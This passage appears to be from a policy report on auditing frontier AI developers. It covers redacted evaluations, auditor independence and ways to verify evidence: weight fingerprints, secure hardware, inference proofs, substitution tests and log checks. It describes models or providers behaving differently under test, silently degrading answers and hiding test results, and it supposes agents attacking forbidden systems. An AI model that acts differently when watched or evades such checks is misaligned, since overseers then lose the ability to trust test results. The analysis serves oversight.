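The contract for the acceleration assessment allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it disclosed that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. By contrast, in its spring pilot with four developers, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

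Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that exactly what was driving the acceleration was commercially sensitive, and that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off.

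The safety reason is serious, because if the acceleration comes from a few techniques that rivals could copy, a full account of the evidence might help several of them accelerate too. But the commercial reason would lead Anthropic to remove much the same material, so readers can't tell which reason decided a particular redaction. METR could challenge a cut that only protected the company from embarrassment, but it would find it much harder to argue against one that protected both profits and safety.

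Readers lose more from the redactions because the evidence is unclear. METR explained that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about which interpretation was best, whereas with one decisive measurement they would have to trust only that METR had copied the number correctly. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

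The problem is clearest in the forecast of future progress. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This may be the most important conclusion for a government deciding how quickly to act, but METR had little confidence in it, having changed its understanding of the possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, so an outside economist or chip engineer who might have noticed a mistake could not examine it.

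METR partly made up for the redactions by including a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see which conclusions rest on hidden material and give them less weight. Some redactions, however, were hard to describe without revealing what they protected.

### Two contracts with the same evaluator

METR's acceleration assessment lets Anthropic redact anything non-public, while the terms for METR's embedded team at the company allow only narrowly defined redactions. METR worked under both arrangements for two weeks in October, but McCandlish said that the assessment is separate from the embedded evaluators and began well before they did. The heavy redactions in the November report therefore don't show that Anthropic broke the promise it made on 15 October.

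They do show what to watch for when the embedded team publishes. Anthropic's October announcement gives compute and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to publish. An account of the acceleration would need to discuss both. If the narrow categories cover them, a similar assessment under the new terms could lose much of the same evidence. METR could object in public, which might embarrass the company into restoring some of it, but the objection itself would not reveal the evidence.

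A broad right to redact also lets a developer weaken deterrence without hiding anything from the evaluator. In the earlier example of a $300 million gain and a $1 billion loss, an evaluator who is always present deters the developer if it finds at least 30 per cent of violations. But much of the loss may come from customers and investors who believe the published finding. If missing evidence leads half of them to dismiss the finding and the loss falls to $500 million, the evaluator has to find at least 60 per cent.

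The right to publish an unfavourable conclusion still matters. Anthropic could not stop METR from reporting that its August account had understated the acceleration, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast, so a finding that Anthropic had ignored a dangerous incident would be a harder test of that right.

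A second assessor could reduce the public's dependence on METR without revealing the evidence to rivals. Suppose a reader initially thinks it equally likely that Anthropic's progress has doubled or has barely changed, and believes METR would report a doubling 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it weren't. A METR report of a doubling should raise the reader's confidence in it from 50 to 80 per cent. If another equally reliable group examined the same material and independently reached the same conclusion, confidence should rise to 94 per cent.

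The gain would be smaller if the second group used METR's methods or knew its answer beforehand, because both groups could make the same mistake. Each additional assessor also adds some risk of a leak. That risk is easier to control with a handful of people working on company devices than with publication, so a second review of the redacted evidence would be a reasonable condition for letting a developer redact so much. Anthropic has instead promised to publish its own analysis of its rate of progress. That analysis may supply more detail, but it will come from the company whose earlier estimate METR found too low.

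## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A second assessor would add much less if Anthropic chose it, paid it and could drop it after an unwelcome finding. An auditor is independent to the extent that the company it audits can't reward or punish it for what it reports. That independence depends on who selects the auditor, who pays it, what other business the two do together, who can end the work, and who decides what the public sees.

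An auditor that takes no fee may still depend on the developer. METR, for example, can study an unreleased model only while the developer gives it access. Other work for the developer can also matter more than the audit fee. Suppose a consultancy earns $10 million from auditing a developer and $200 million from other work for it, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the client by ten percentage points. The report would cost the consultancy an expected $1 million in audit fees and $20 million in other income, so a rule that covered only audit fees would leave most of the financial pressure in place.

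*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that assessors may own shares in a developer, rely on it for repeat contracts or hope to work there later. It gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

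The team that tested extra pollution inspections in Gujarat also tested whether private auditors would be more honest under different terms. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 industrial plants. Since 1996, highly polluting plants had needed a yearly audit from a private firm that they hired and paid.

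Plants that reported paying for an audit paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480). The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

At 233 of the plants, the researchers changed the terms in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
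- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

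The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

The ordinary audits were badly unreliable. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7 per cent of plants above the legal limit, while the repeat checks found 59 per cent. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were inventing figures that showed plants narrowly passing.

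Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new terms cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The result therefore can't be due to better auditors joining the new scheme.

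The figures imply that ordinary auditors reported about 35 violations for every 100 that the repeat checks found, while auditors on the new terms reported about 86. A biased auditor lowers the detection probability q just as a hidden log does. In the earlier example of a $300 million gain and a $1 billion loss, the chance of an audit would have to be at least 86 per cent to deter the developer if q were 0.35, but only 35 per cent if q were 0.86.

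Pollution also fell, by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much readings vary). Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate by a third to a half, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limits. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened the plant with closure or cut off its power over 70 per cent of the time. It did so less than 10 per cent of the time for plants less than 50 per cent over the limit, so these plants had little to fear from an honest report.

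Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also warn that the effect might fade over time, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimate that the scheme cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

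### What AI auditing has and lacks

| Feature of the Gujarat scheme | AI auditing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| An outsider assigns the auditor | Developers choose their own embedded evaluators |
| A central pool pays | Donations fund most of METR's work, while Anthropic pays Accenture directly |
| Another team repeats a random share of the work without warning | No routine equivalent |
| Accurate auditors earn more | No equivalent |
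| Both teams can measure the same thing | Possible for many tests of a model, but not for judgements about a company's practices |
| A regulator often punishes the worst violations | The EU can impose fines but has so far relied mainly on requests for information |

Repeat checks would be the easiest feature to copy. A developer could keep the exact version of the model that the auditor tested, along with its safeguards, and a second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests. If the auditor had falsified 5 of 100 results, a random 20 would have about a 68 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The second team would have to run each test several times, because a model can pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

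A bonus for accuracy would be harder to apply to AI audits. Two honest teams may read the same logs and disagree about whether a developer's monitoring is good enough, and they can't settle the question by taking another sample, as pollution auditors can at an outlet pipe. If auditors earned more for agreeing with a second team that checked their work, they would have a reason to guess what that team was likely to conclude.

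### METR's pilot with four developers

The terms of METR's spring 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI left the companies with considerable influence, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about this. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

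The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR considers this an improvement, since some earlier agreements required it to submit reports for approval. But it acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information. This probably made companies easier to recruit, but it could also make the results look better than they should. Suppose ten companies joined, three of them had serious problems, and two of those three left quietly. Readers would see a serious problem at one company in eight instead of three in ten. METR could prevent this by naming the participants at the start, though a cautious company might then refuse to join.

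METR also says its need for good working relationships affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment".

Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice. But if METR left out weak claims that were unflattering to a company and kept equally weak ones that flattered it, its report would be biased even if every sentence was defensible. Outsiders can't check this, because they don't know what METR left out. METR stands by its conclusions. In future it could record the claims it drops and let an independent reviewer compare the flattering ones with the others.

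A reader commented under METR's post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That may have become less true since Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give evaluators access. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the companies as now seeking support from a handful of small groups. METR's October terms with Anthropic give the company no veto over findings, which is some evidence that evaluators have gained bargaining power.

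That power still varies by project. Tom's Guide noted that when METR reviewed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

METR's critics worry more about personal ties than about contracts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its connections with Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. These rules don't cover friendships or shared beliefs, which are hard to avoid in such a small field. METR's November finding that Anthropic had understated its rate of progress is evidence against simple favouritism, though one critical report can't rule out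 a milder bias.

### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

The consultancy Accenture had close commercial ties to Anthropic before becoming its evaluator. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture also advertises Cyber.AI, a security product the two companies launched together. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

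These ties could influence Accenture even if Anthropic never pressured it. Accenture earns money by helping other companies adopt Claude, so a public finding that Claude was unsafe could reduce its own sales. A finding about hacking might also hurt a product that carries Accenture's name.

On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the appointment, more than 100 AI researchers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter about embedded evaluators. According to The Straits Times, they wanted evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they said, frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and its pay should not depend on its findings.

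Accenture's joint business with Anthropic seems to break the condition on other business. Anthropic funds the evaluation directly, which doesn't break the letter's condition on pay as long as the fee is the same whatever Accenture finds. But even with a fixed fee, an auditor's future pay can depend on its findings if the developer decides whether to renew the contract. The condition on pay would be stronger if it also covered renewals.

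Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It said funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, but that it would pay Accenture directly for now because the work was urgent. It also argued that Accenture would bring useful knowledge of how businesses use AI. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic plans to use several evaluators under different funding arrangements, including nonprofits that cover their own costs.

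Using several evaluators would help if they examined some of the same questions, because Accenture would then risk public embarrassment if it missed a problem that METR found. If Anthropic gave each evaluator a separate subject, none of the others could contradict Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. That would not necessarily remove the conflict, because Accenture also announced a commercial partnership with OpenAI in December 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

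Accenture and Anthropic could reduce the conflict of interest without ending the appointment. Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluation, could keep its staff's pay and promotion separate from sales of Claude. Accenture could publish its total income from Anthropic-related work. A fixed-term contract that Anthropic could not cancel because of a finding would protect the evaluators from dismissal.

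### Other ways to appoint and pay auditors

With public auditors, developers would control neither the choice of auditor nor the payment. Stein and colleagues recommend funding both public and outside auditors with a mix of public money and industry fees. But public auditors depend on politicians, who may want a national industry to succeed. The American testing centre received no money from developers, but in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments.

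A levy would make developers pay for audits without letting them decide who gets the money. A levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $20 million a year from a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion. That would cover the computing costs, but not the salaries, for 50 studies like METR's six-day analysis of the Hugging Face attack. The law would have to fix the rate and keep developers from controlling the fund, because otherwise developers could punish a critical auditor by cutting its budget.

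Industries sometimes organise joint inspections before governments require them. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an inspection association, the origin of the TÜV safety inspectors. Boiler owners had a strong interest in accurate inspections because an explosion would destroy their own property. An AI developer may bear only a small part of the harm its model causes, so a voluntary inspection association for AI would probably need more outside control.

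Random assignment would prevent a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor. If one of six auditors is lenient, a developer with a free choice can pick it every time, while a random draw would select it one time in six. But the draw offers less protection when few auditors are qualified. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and AI has far fewer. If only two of the six could test a model's knowledge of virology, and the lenient one was among them, the draw would select it half the time.

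Stein and colleagues suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise. A regulator could draw lots among those with the right skills. Duflo and colleagues note that longer assignments may work better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. An auditor of an AI developer might therefore serve a single, non-renewable three-year term, during which the developer could not dismiss it.

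Accreditation sets a minimum standard for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House Accord calls for outside assessors but doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires. She wants assessors to disclose commercial ties before they start and to accept independent reviews of their work. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from such a rule, but the gap she identifies is real. Under the Accord's wording, a company could arguably hire the firm that designed its safety controls to assess them.

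Accreditation may achieve little by itself. Gujarat already certified its auditors and renewed their certificates every two years. It barred audit firms from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row and could strike them off for false reports. But auditors still had reason to please the plants that hired them, and false reports were common.

Two California bills from 2025 tried to address the problem by accrediting or registering auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have given developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. A register could help investigators see which firms had passed companies that later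 had serious incidents, but it wouldn't change who hired the auditor.

Evaluators have also written their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, developed AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. A small nonprofit can cite such a standard when a developer asks for the right to edit its report, and rivals that follow the same standard can't win the contract by granting that right. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so a developer can still hire an evaluator that doesn't follow it. A law or a large customer could make it more effective by requiring evaluations that meet it.

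### Capture and the shortage of auditors

Capture is when an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, warned in a September 2026 paper about capture and "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new competitors. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the group also criticises industry proposals in the paper for focusing on catastrophic risks, which could leave out harms to civil rights.

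Large developers could still capture a pool of randomly assigned auditors. If they helped write the standard, even auditors paid a fixed fee might check only what those developers found convenient. Regulators could counter this by giving civil rights groups and independent scientists a say in what auditors examine. An expensive audit could also suit a developer with $20 billion in turnover, because a small rival might be unable to afford it. A levy based on turnover would reduce that advantage.

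Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the paper, also argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The evidence from Gujarat supports her argument, since honest reports there mainly changed the behaviour of plants that expected severe penalties.

The main argument against strict independence rules is that they might leave nobody to do the work. Suppose ten organisations can assess whether a model hides its aims. A ban on other business with developers excludes three, a ban on free computing excludes four more, and two of the remaining three are busy. The last one could ask for almost any terms, or make a mistake that nobody else is available to catch. Demand will also grow when Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028.

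Former employees of developers often know best where to look, but Koivula and Tlaie note that these people may hold shares in the developer that they can't sell for some time. Excluding them all would deprive auditors of a lot of expertise. An evaluator could instead keep them off assessments of their former employer while they hold its shares, and publish the arrangement.

The shortage excuses some conflicts better than others. METR would struggle to replace the free computing it gets from developers, and disclosing it lets readers take it into account. But a ban on editing rights, or on pay that depends on findings, would disqualify few evaluators that could do honest work. Accenture's other business falls between these cases. If Anthropic needs Accenture's staff immediately, an exception with an end date would be easier to defend than a permanent one.

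The shortage also doesn't explain why Anthropic has to pay its evaluator directly. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", but Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation. That averages at least $200 million a year, twice what Jay Obernolte thinks the American testing centre will eventually cost. Some of the money may pay for Anthropic's own tools and staff, but even a quarter of it could start a shared fund. Anthropic and other willing developers could contribute to the fund and let trustees they don't appoint choose the auditors.

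## How outsiders can check evidence the developer supplies

Even an auditor chosen and paid by independent trustees would work mostly from evidence the developer supplied. The model tested may not be the one that customers or staff use, the records may have gaps, and the developer's statements about its models and practices may be false. A developer could prove that the auditor tested the right model and still supply incomplete records or make false statements.

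### Volkswagen's emissions fraud

Between 2008 and 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, so cars that passed in the laboratory gave off far more nitrogen oxides in traffic. The regulators had tested real cars and measured their emissions correctly, but they wrongly assumed that the cars behaved the same way outside the laboratory.

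The researchers who exposed Volkswagen's fraud found it by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected American diesels to be fairly clean because US limits were strict, and hoped its test results would help improve European cars. Engineers at West Virginia University fitted cars with portable instruments and drove them on ordinary roads, where Volkswagen's emissions reached up to 35 times the US limit. Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults. It admitted the deception in 2015, after regulators made clear they wouldn't approve its next diesel models without a proper explanation.

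An AI developer could do something similar by recognising likely testers and giving them a safer model than everyone else gets. The technology to do this already exists. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for its model Claude Fable that the system would silently give worse answers if a classifier detected someone using Fable to develop frontier models. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* recounts that Anthropic dropped this practice after a public outcry and now visibly hands such requests to a weaker model. Anthropic wasn't trying to fool auditors, but as Forethought points out, a company could make such changes without telling anyone and apply them to a very small group of users.

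The comparison with cars is imperfect. Anyone could take a Volkswagen away from its maker and drive it, but a frontier model usually stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can see a tester's questions, and outsiders can't buy an internal-only model. Volkswagen's engineers also wrote the cheating software deliberately, whereas a model may behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it. A difference between a model's behavior in testing and in use is therefore weaker evidence of fraud than it was for cars, but it is an equally good reason to distrust the test.

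### Publishing a model's fingerprint

To address the first doubt, a developer can commit itself to one model. It uses a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string called a fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one or to work back from the fingerprint to the weights. The procedure has four steps:

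1. The developer fixes a version of the model and computes the fingerprint of its weights.
2. It publishes the fingerprint before the audit starts.
3. The auditor computes the fingerprint of the weights on the test machine and checks that it matches.
4. After release, the developer shows that answers to users come from weights with that fingerprint.

The first three steps need only ordinary software, provided the auditor can trust the machine that does the calculation. The fourth is hard because nothing connects a fingerprint to any particular answer. A developer could publish the fingerprint of the model the auditor tested and serve a different model.

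A model's answers also depend on more than its weights. Anthropic's methods for degrading Fable's answers included changing the prompt, which would have left the weights and their fingerprint unchanged. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, proposes a commitment that also covers hidden prompts, number formats and the rule for choosing each word. A broader commitment would change more often, so auditors would have to decide which changes require a new test.

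### Secure hardware

Some processors have a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner can't normally read or alter. When a developer loads a model there, the hardware records a fingerprint of the software and weights and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one for the model the auditor tested. If both checks pass and the hardware is sound, answers from the sealed area came from that model.

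Running a small model in secure mode reduces its output only a little. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a model with 8 billion weights on one Nvidia H100 chip. The secure mode reduced output by under 3 per cent with 64 requests at a time, and by 15 per cent with a single request. Current secure hardware typically can't run the most powerful models at scale, because their weights fill several terabytes of memory, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers.

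The auditor also has to trust the manufacturer, which manages the keys, and whoever has physical control of the chips. Secure hardware gives limited protection against a skilled attacker who can open the machine. That matters more in an audit than in ordinary security, because the company under suspicion owns the machine. Developers do have their own reasons to adopt the technology. Anthropic has described it as a way to protect its weights from thieves and to show that users' data stays private.

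### Proving where an answer came from

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The developer writes the model's computation as a long list of equations between whole numbers, and commits to the weights and the intermediate results. It then answers random challenges that it couldn't predict when it committed. If it had changed a step, it would almost certainly fail. Anyone can check the proof, and some designs reveal nothing about the weights.

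Until recently, proving a model's computation was too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days if each token needed its own pass. Newer systems prove a whole text at once. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor, at a cost of about 6 cents. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

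According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve system proves answers from a much larger model, the open Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 401 billion weights and uses 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve hides the weights and handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as a fast commercial set-up takes to read the same text. By default, each proof covers only the one token that follows a 1,024-token passage.

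Sable and FlashProve both produce proofs for a whole-number version of a model, whereas commercial servers use faster, slightly inexact arithmetic. In Solberg's main test, the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original model's at 86.3 per cent of positions. Whole-number versions of two related models still scored within 1.7 points of their originals on two standard benchmarks, so such a version may be good enough to sell. But the developer would have to serve that version to customers, or the proofs would concern a model that nobody uses. Solberg also estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal the model's weights, which is a drawback for companies that keep them secret.

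Proving only part of the computation takes less work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method in which the developer seals a record of the whole computation before learning which randomly chosen parts it must prove. The paper reports one trial, on a model with 70 billion weights. Sampling is much better at catching large changes than small ones. If half the parts are false, ten random checks will find at least one 99.9 per cent of the time, but if 1 per cent are false, 100 checks will miss them all more than a third of the time.

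Song's design also uses sampling, and it works with a server's normal arithmetic. With its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every answer and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10 per cent would mean the proof took roughly 6.6 times as much computation. Song reports that a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of processor time. Model size is a problem for other tools too. In tests reported in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), DeepProve didn't run in any configuration on a model with 7 billion weights.

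A regulator wouldn't need a proof of every answer. Suppose proving an answer takes 50 times as much computation as producing it. If the developer committed to all its answers and the regulator then picked one in 1,000 for proof, the proofs would add about 5 per cent to the total computation. This is another form of reserve capacity, since the developer has to keep every answer provable without knowing which the regulator will choose.

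Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports in an update of 19 October 2026 that the company has also built a prototype for its production systems to check whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which has already exposed one rare, harmless fault. The company now calls the project "inference verification" instead of "provable inference", because it thinks several methods could give high assurance. So far Anthropic is checking itself, and an auditor would need its own way to verify the signatures and to confirm that the weights behind them are the ones the auditor tested.

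A checker who has the weights can do without a proof by running the model again on the same input and comparing the answers. They should match exactly if the checker also knows the hardware, the software versions and how many requests the server was handling at once. Otherwise the checker has to allow for small differences. *DiFR* reports that such a comparison can detect a heavily compressed version of a model within 300 tokens. An embedded evaluator could do this on the developer's machines, and the EU's AI Office could do it with weights it had demanded.

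### Spotting a substitute from its answers

Most outsiders have only black-box access, often through an API, which lets other software send requests to a model. They have to judge from the model's answers alone.

Some resellers seem to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. The researchers tested 24 connections from three services, and 11 failed a check of whether the answers resembled those of the advertised model. One Gemini model scored 84 per cent on medical questions through Google but about 37 per cent through the resellers. An auditor who buys access through a reseller may therefore be testing the wrong model. These findings don't show that Google or OpenAI substitutes models, and the same method can't check their official services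 because it uses them as the reference.

Subtle substitutions are much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of a compressed version, which is cheaper to run. The classifiers did no better than chance, although similar ones can tell unrelated models apart about 98 per cent of the time. A statistical comparison of many answers worked better for some large models but was useless when only a fifth of the answers came from the substitute. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, much as Volkswagen's software recognised the official test.

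*API-TAIL* (2026) treats occasional model substitution as the important case, because it saves the provider money and leaves most answers unchanged. Its method requires the auditor to run the advertised model, so it suits open models better than closed ones. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), many methods depend on access that outside auditors of commercial services don't have.

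Tests for model substitution can also flag honest changes. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged 78 per cent of real substitutions and only 8 per cent of small changes to a setting that controls randomness. But it also flagged 61 per cent of cases where the model was the same and only its reasoning effort had changed. An alarm from such a test could justify a for-cause inspection, but it would be weak grounds for a fine.

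### Looking for missing records

To find a model that the developer left off its list, an auditor needs records that somebody else keeps, or that the developer created before it knew what it might want to hide. Knowing which model gave an answer doesn't help the auditor find unlisted models.

Computing power is a good place to start because large training runs use so much of it. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for 90 days, which gives it 216 million chip-hours. It declares that it used 195 million for training, testing and serving customers. The other 21 million would have kept about 9,700 chips busy for the whole period, enough for a substantial undeclared run. There may be an innocent explanation, since chips fail, jobs crash and machines stand idle. To check, the auditor could ask for repair records and the logs of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips.

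Cloud invoices and electricity bills help because the developer doesn't write them. Invoices are less independent if the cloud company is a major investor in the developer, or if the developer runs its own data centres, as Google does. Sensors that measure power use could provide another check. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes their readings as noisy and coarse, which limits what they reveal about a developer's secrets but also about a violation. A small run can easily go unnoticed in the totals. Retraining a model on 1,000 chips for two days would take 48,000 chip-hours, or about 0.02 per cent of the total in this example.

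Raw logs can show smaller events. When an auditor makes a surprise request for them, the deadline should be too short for anyone to rewrite them convincingly. The auditor should ask for the original files, since a summary may leave something out. This check could be much stronger if the developer sent the regulator a fingerprint of each day's logs every night. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the logs' contents, but changing even one line later would cause a mismatch. The check would still miss any event that nobody logged.

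Like most work, a safety test leaves traces in several places, which may include the scheduler, the storage bill, the monitoring system and the messages of the staff who ran it. Someone who deletes the result to hide the test has to remove the other traces too. Comparing these records is less useful if one administrator can edit them all.

Anthropic wants comprehensive, central records of its critical AI development by January 2027, and plans to use AI to search them for problems. Inspectors could work faster with these records, but they would also need access to the separate systems that feed them, because the central records would lack anything those systems failed to send.

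### Checking what people say

Auditors can test an account of events by asking two employees about it before either knows what the other said. If a manager says that training never stopped and an engineer remembers a two-day pause, the auditor knows which logs to read. Agreement proves less, because both may have attended the same briefing or heard the same wrong story. Questions with answers that auditors can check against records, such as who was on call that night, are more useful than general ones.

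A signed attestation commits a company to a statement that someone could later prove false. "Our testing was thorough" is too vague for this. The company could instead state that it has given the auditor every result from its tests of a model's hacking ability between two dates, including tests that staff stopped early. An executive who has to sign that has a reason to check with staff first, and may learn of results that never reached management.

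The attestation also needs to cover misleading omissions, like the one METR found in Anthropic's public account of how fast its research was speeding up. In a stricter attestation, the signer would also state that they know of nothing left out that would substantially change a reader's conclusion.

False statements should carry a penalty. The $1 million maximum penalty in California's SB 53 also applies to a large developer's materially false statements about its compliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Personal liability for the executive who signed the statement would probably have more effect, at least if it covered carelessness as well as deliberate lies.

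### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can reveal problems that auditors didn't think to ask about, if they can do so without losing their jobs. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who disclose catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that companies must also provide an anonymous way to report dangers. If an employee shows that retaliation was probably a factor, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct. Courts can make the company pay the employee's legal fees.

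The main weakness is the law's narrow coverage. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out contractors, consultants and outside auditors. An accountant who noticed millions of unexplained chip-hours might therefore have no protection under SB 53, though other California laws might help. The threshold is also high, because a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee who knows only that a worrying test result has disappeared may be unable to tell whether it points to a risk that large.

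A bill in Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and a wider range of dangers and violations. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, and that it was still pending in November. Illinois's new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, includes whistleblower protections, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

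Legal protection doesn't remove all the risk of speaking up. A lawsuit can take years, and an engineer who wins may still struggle to find work in a field with only a handful of frontier developers. Whistleblowers can also be mistaken or have a grudge, so an auditor should treat a report as a lead and look for the logs or messages that would confirm it.

### One missing test result

Suppose a developer runs 20 tests of whether its agents attack forbidden systems, and the agents fail only the last. If the developer deletes that result and reports the other 19, its file will look the same to an auditor as the file of an honest developer that has a similar model and ran only 19 tests, all of which its agents passed.

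| Check | Can it tell the two developers apart? |
|---|---|
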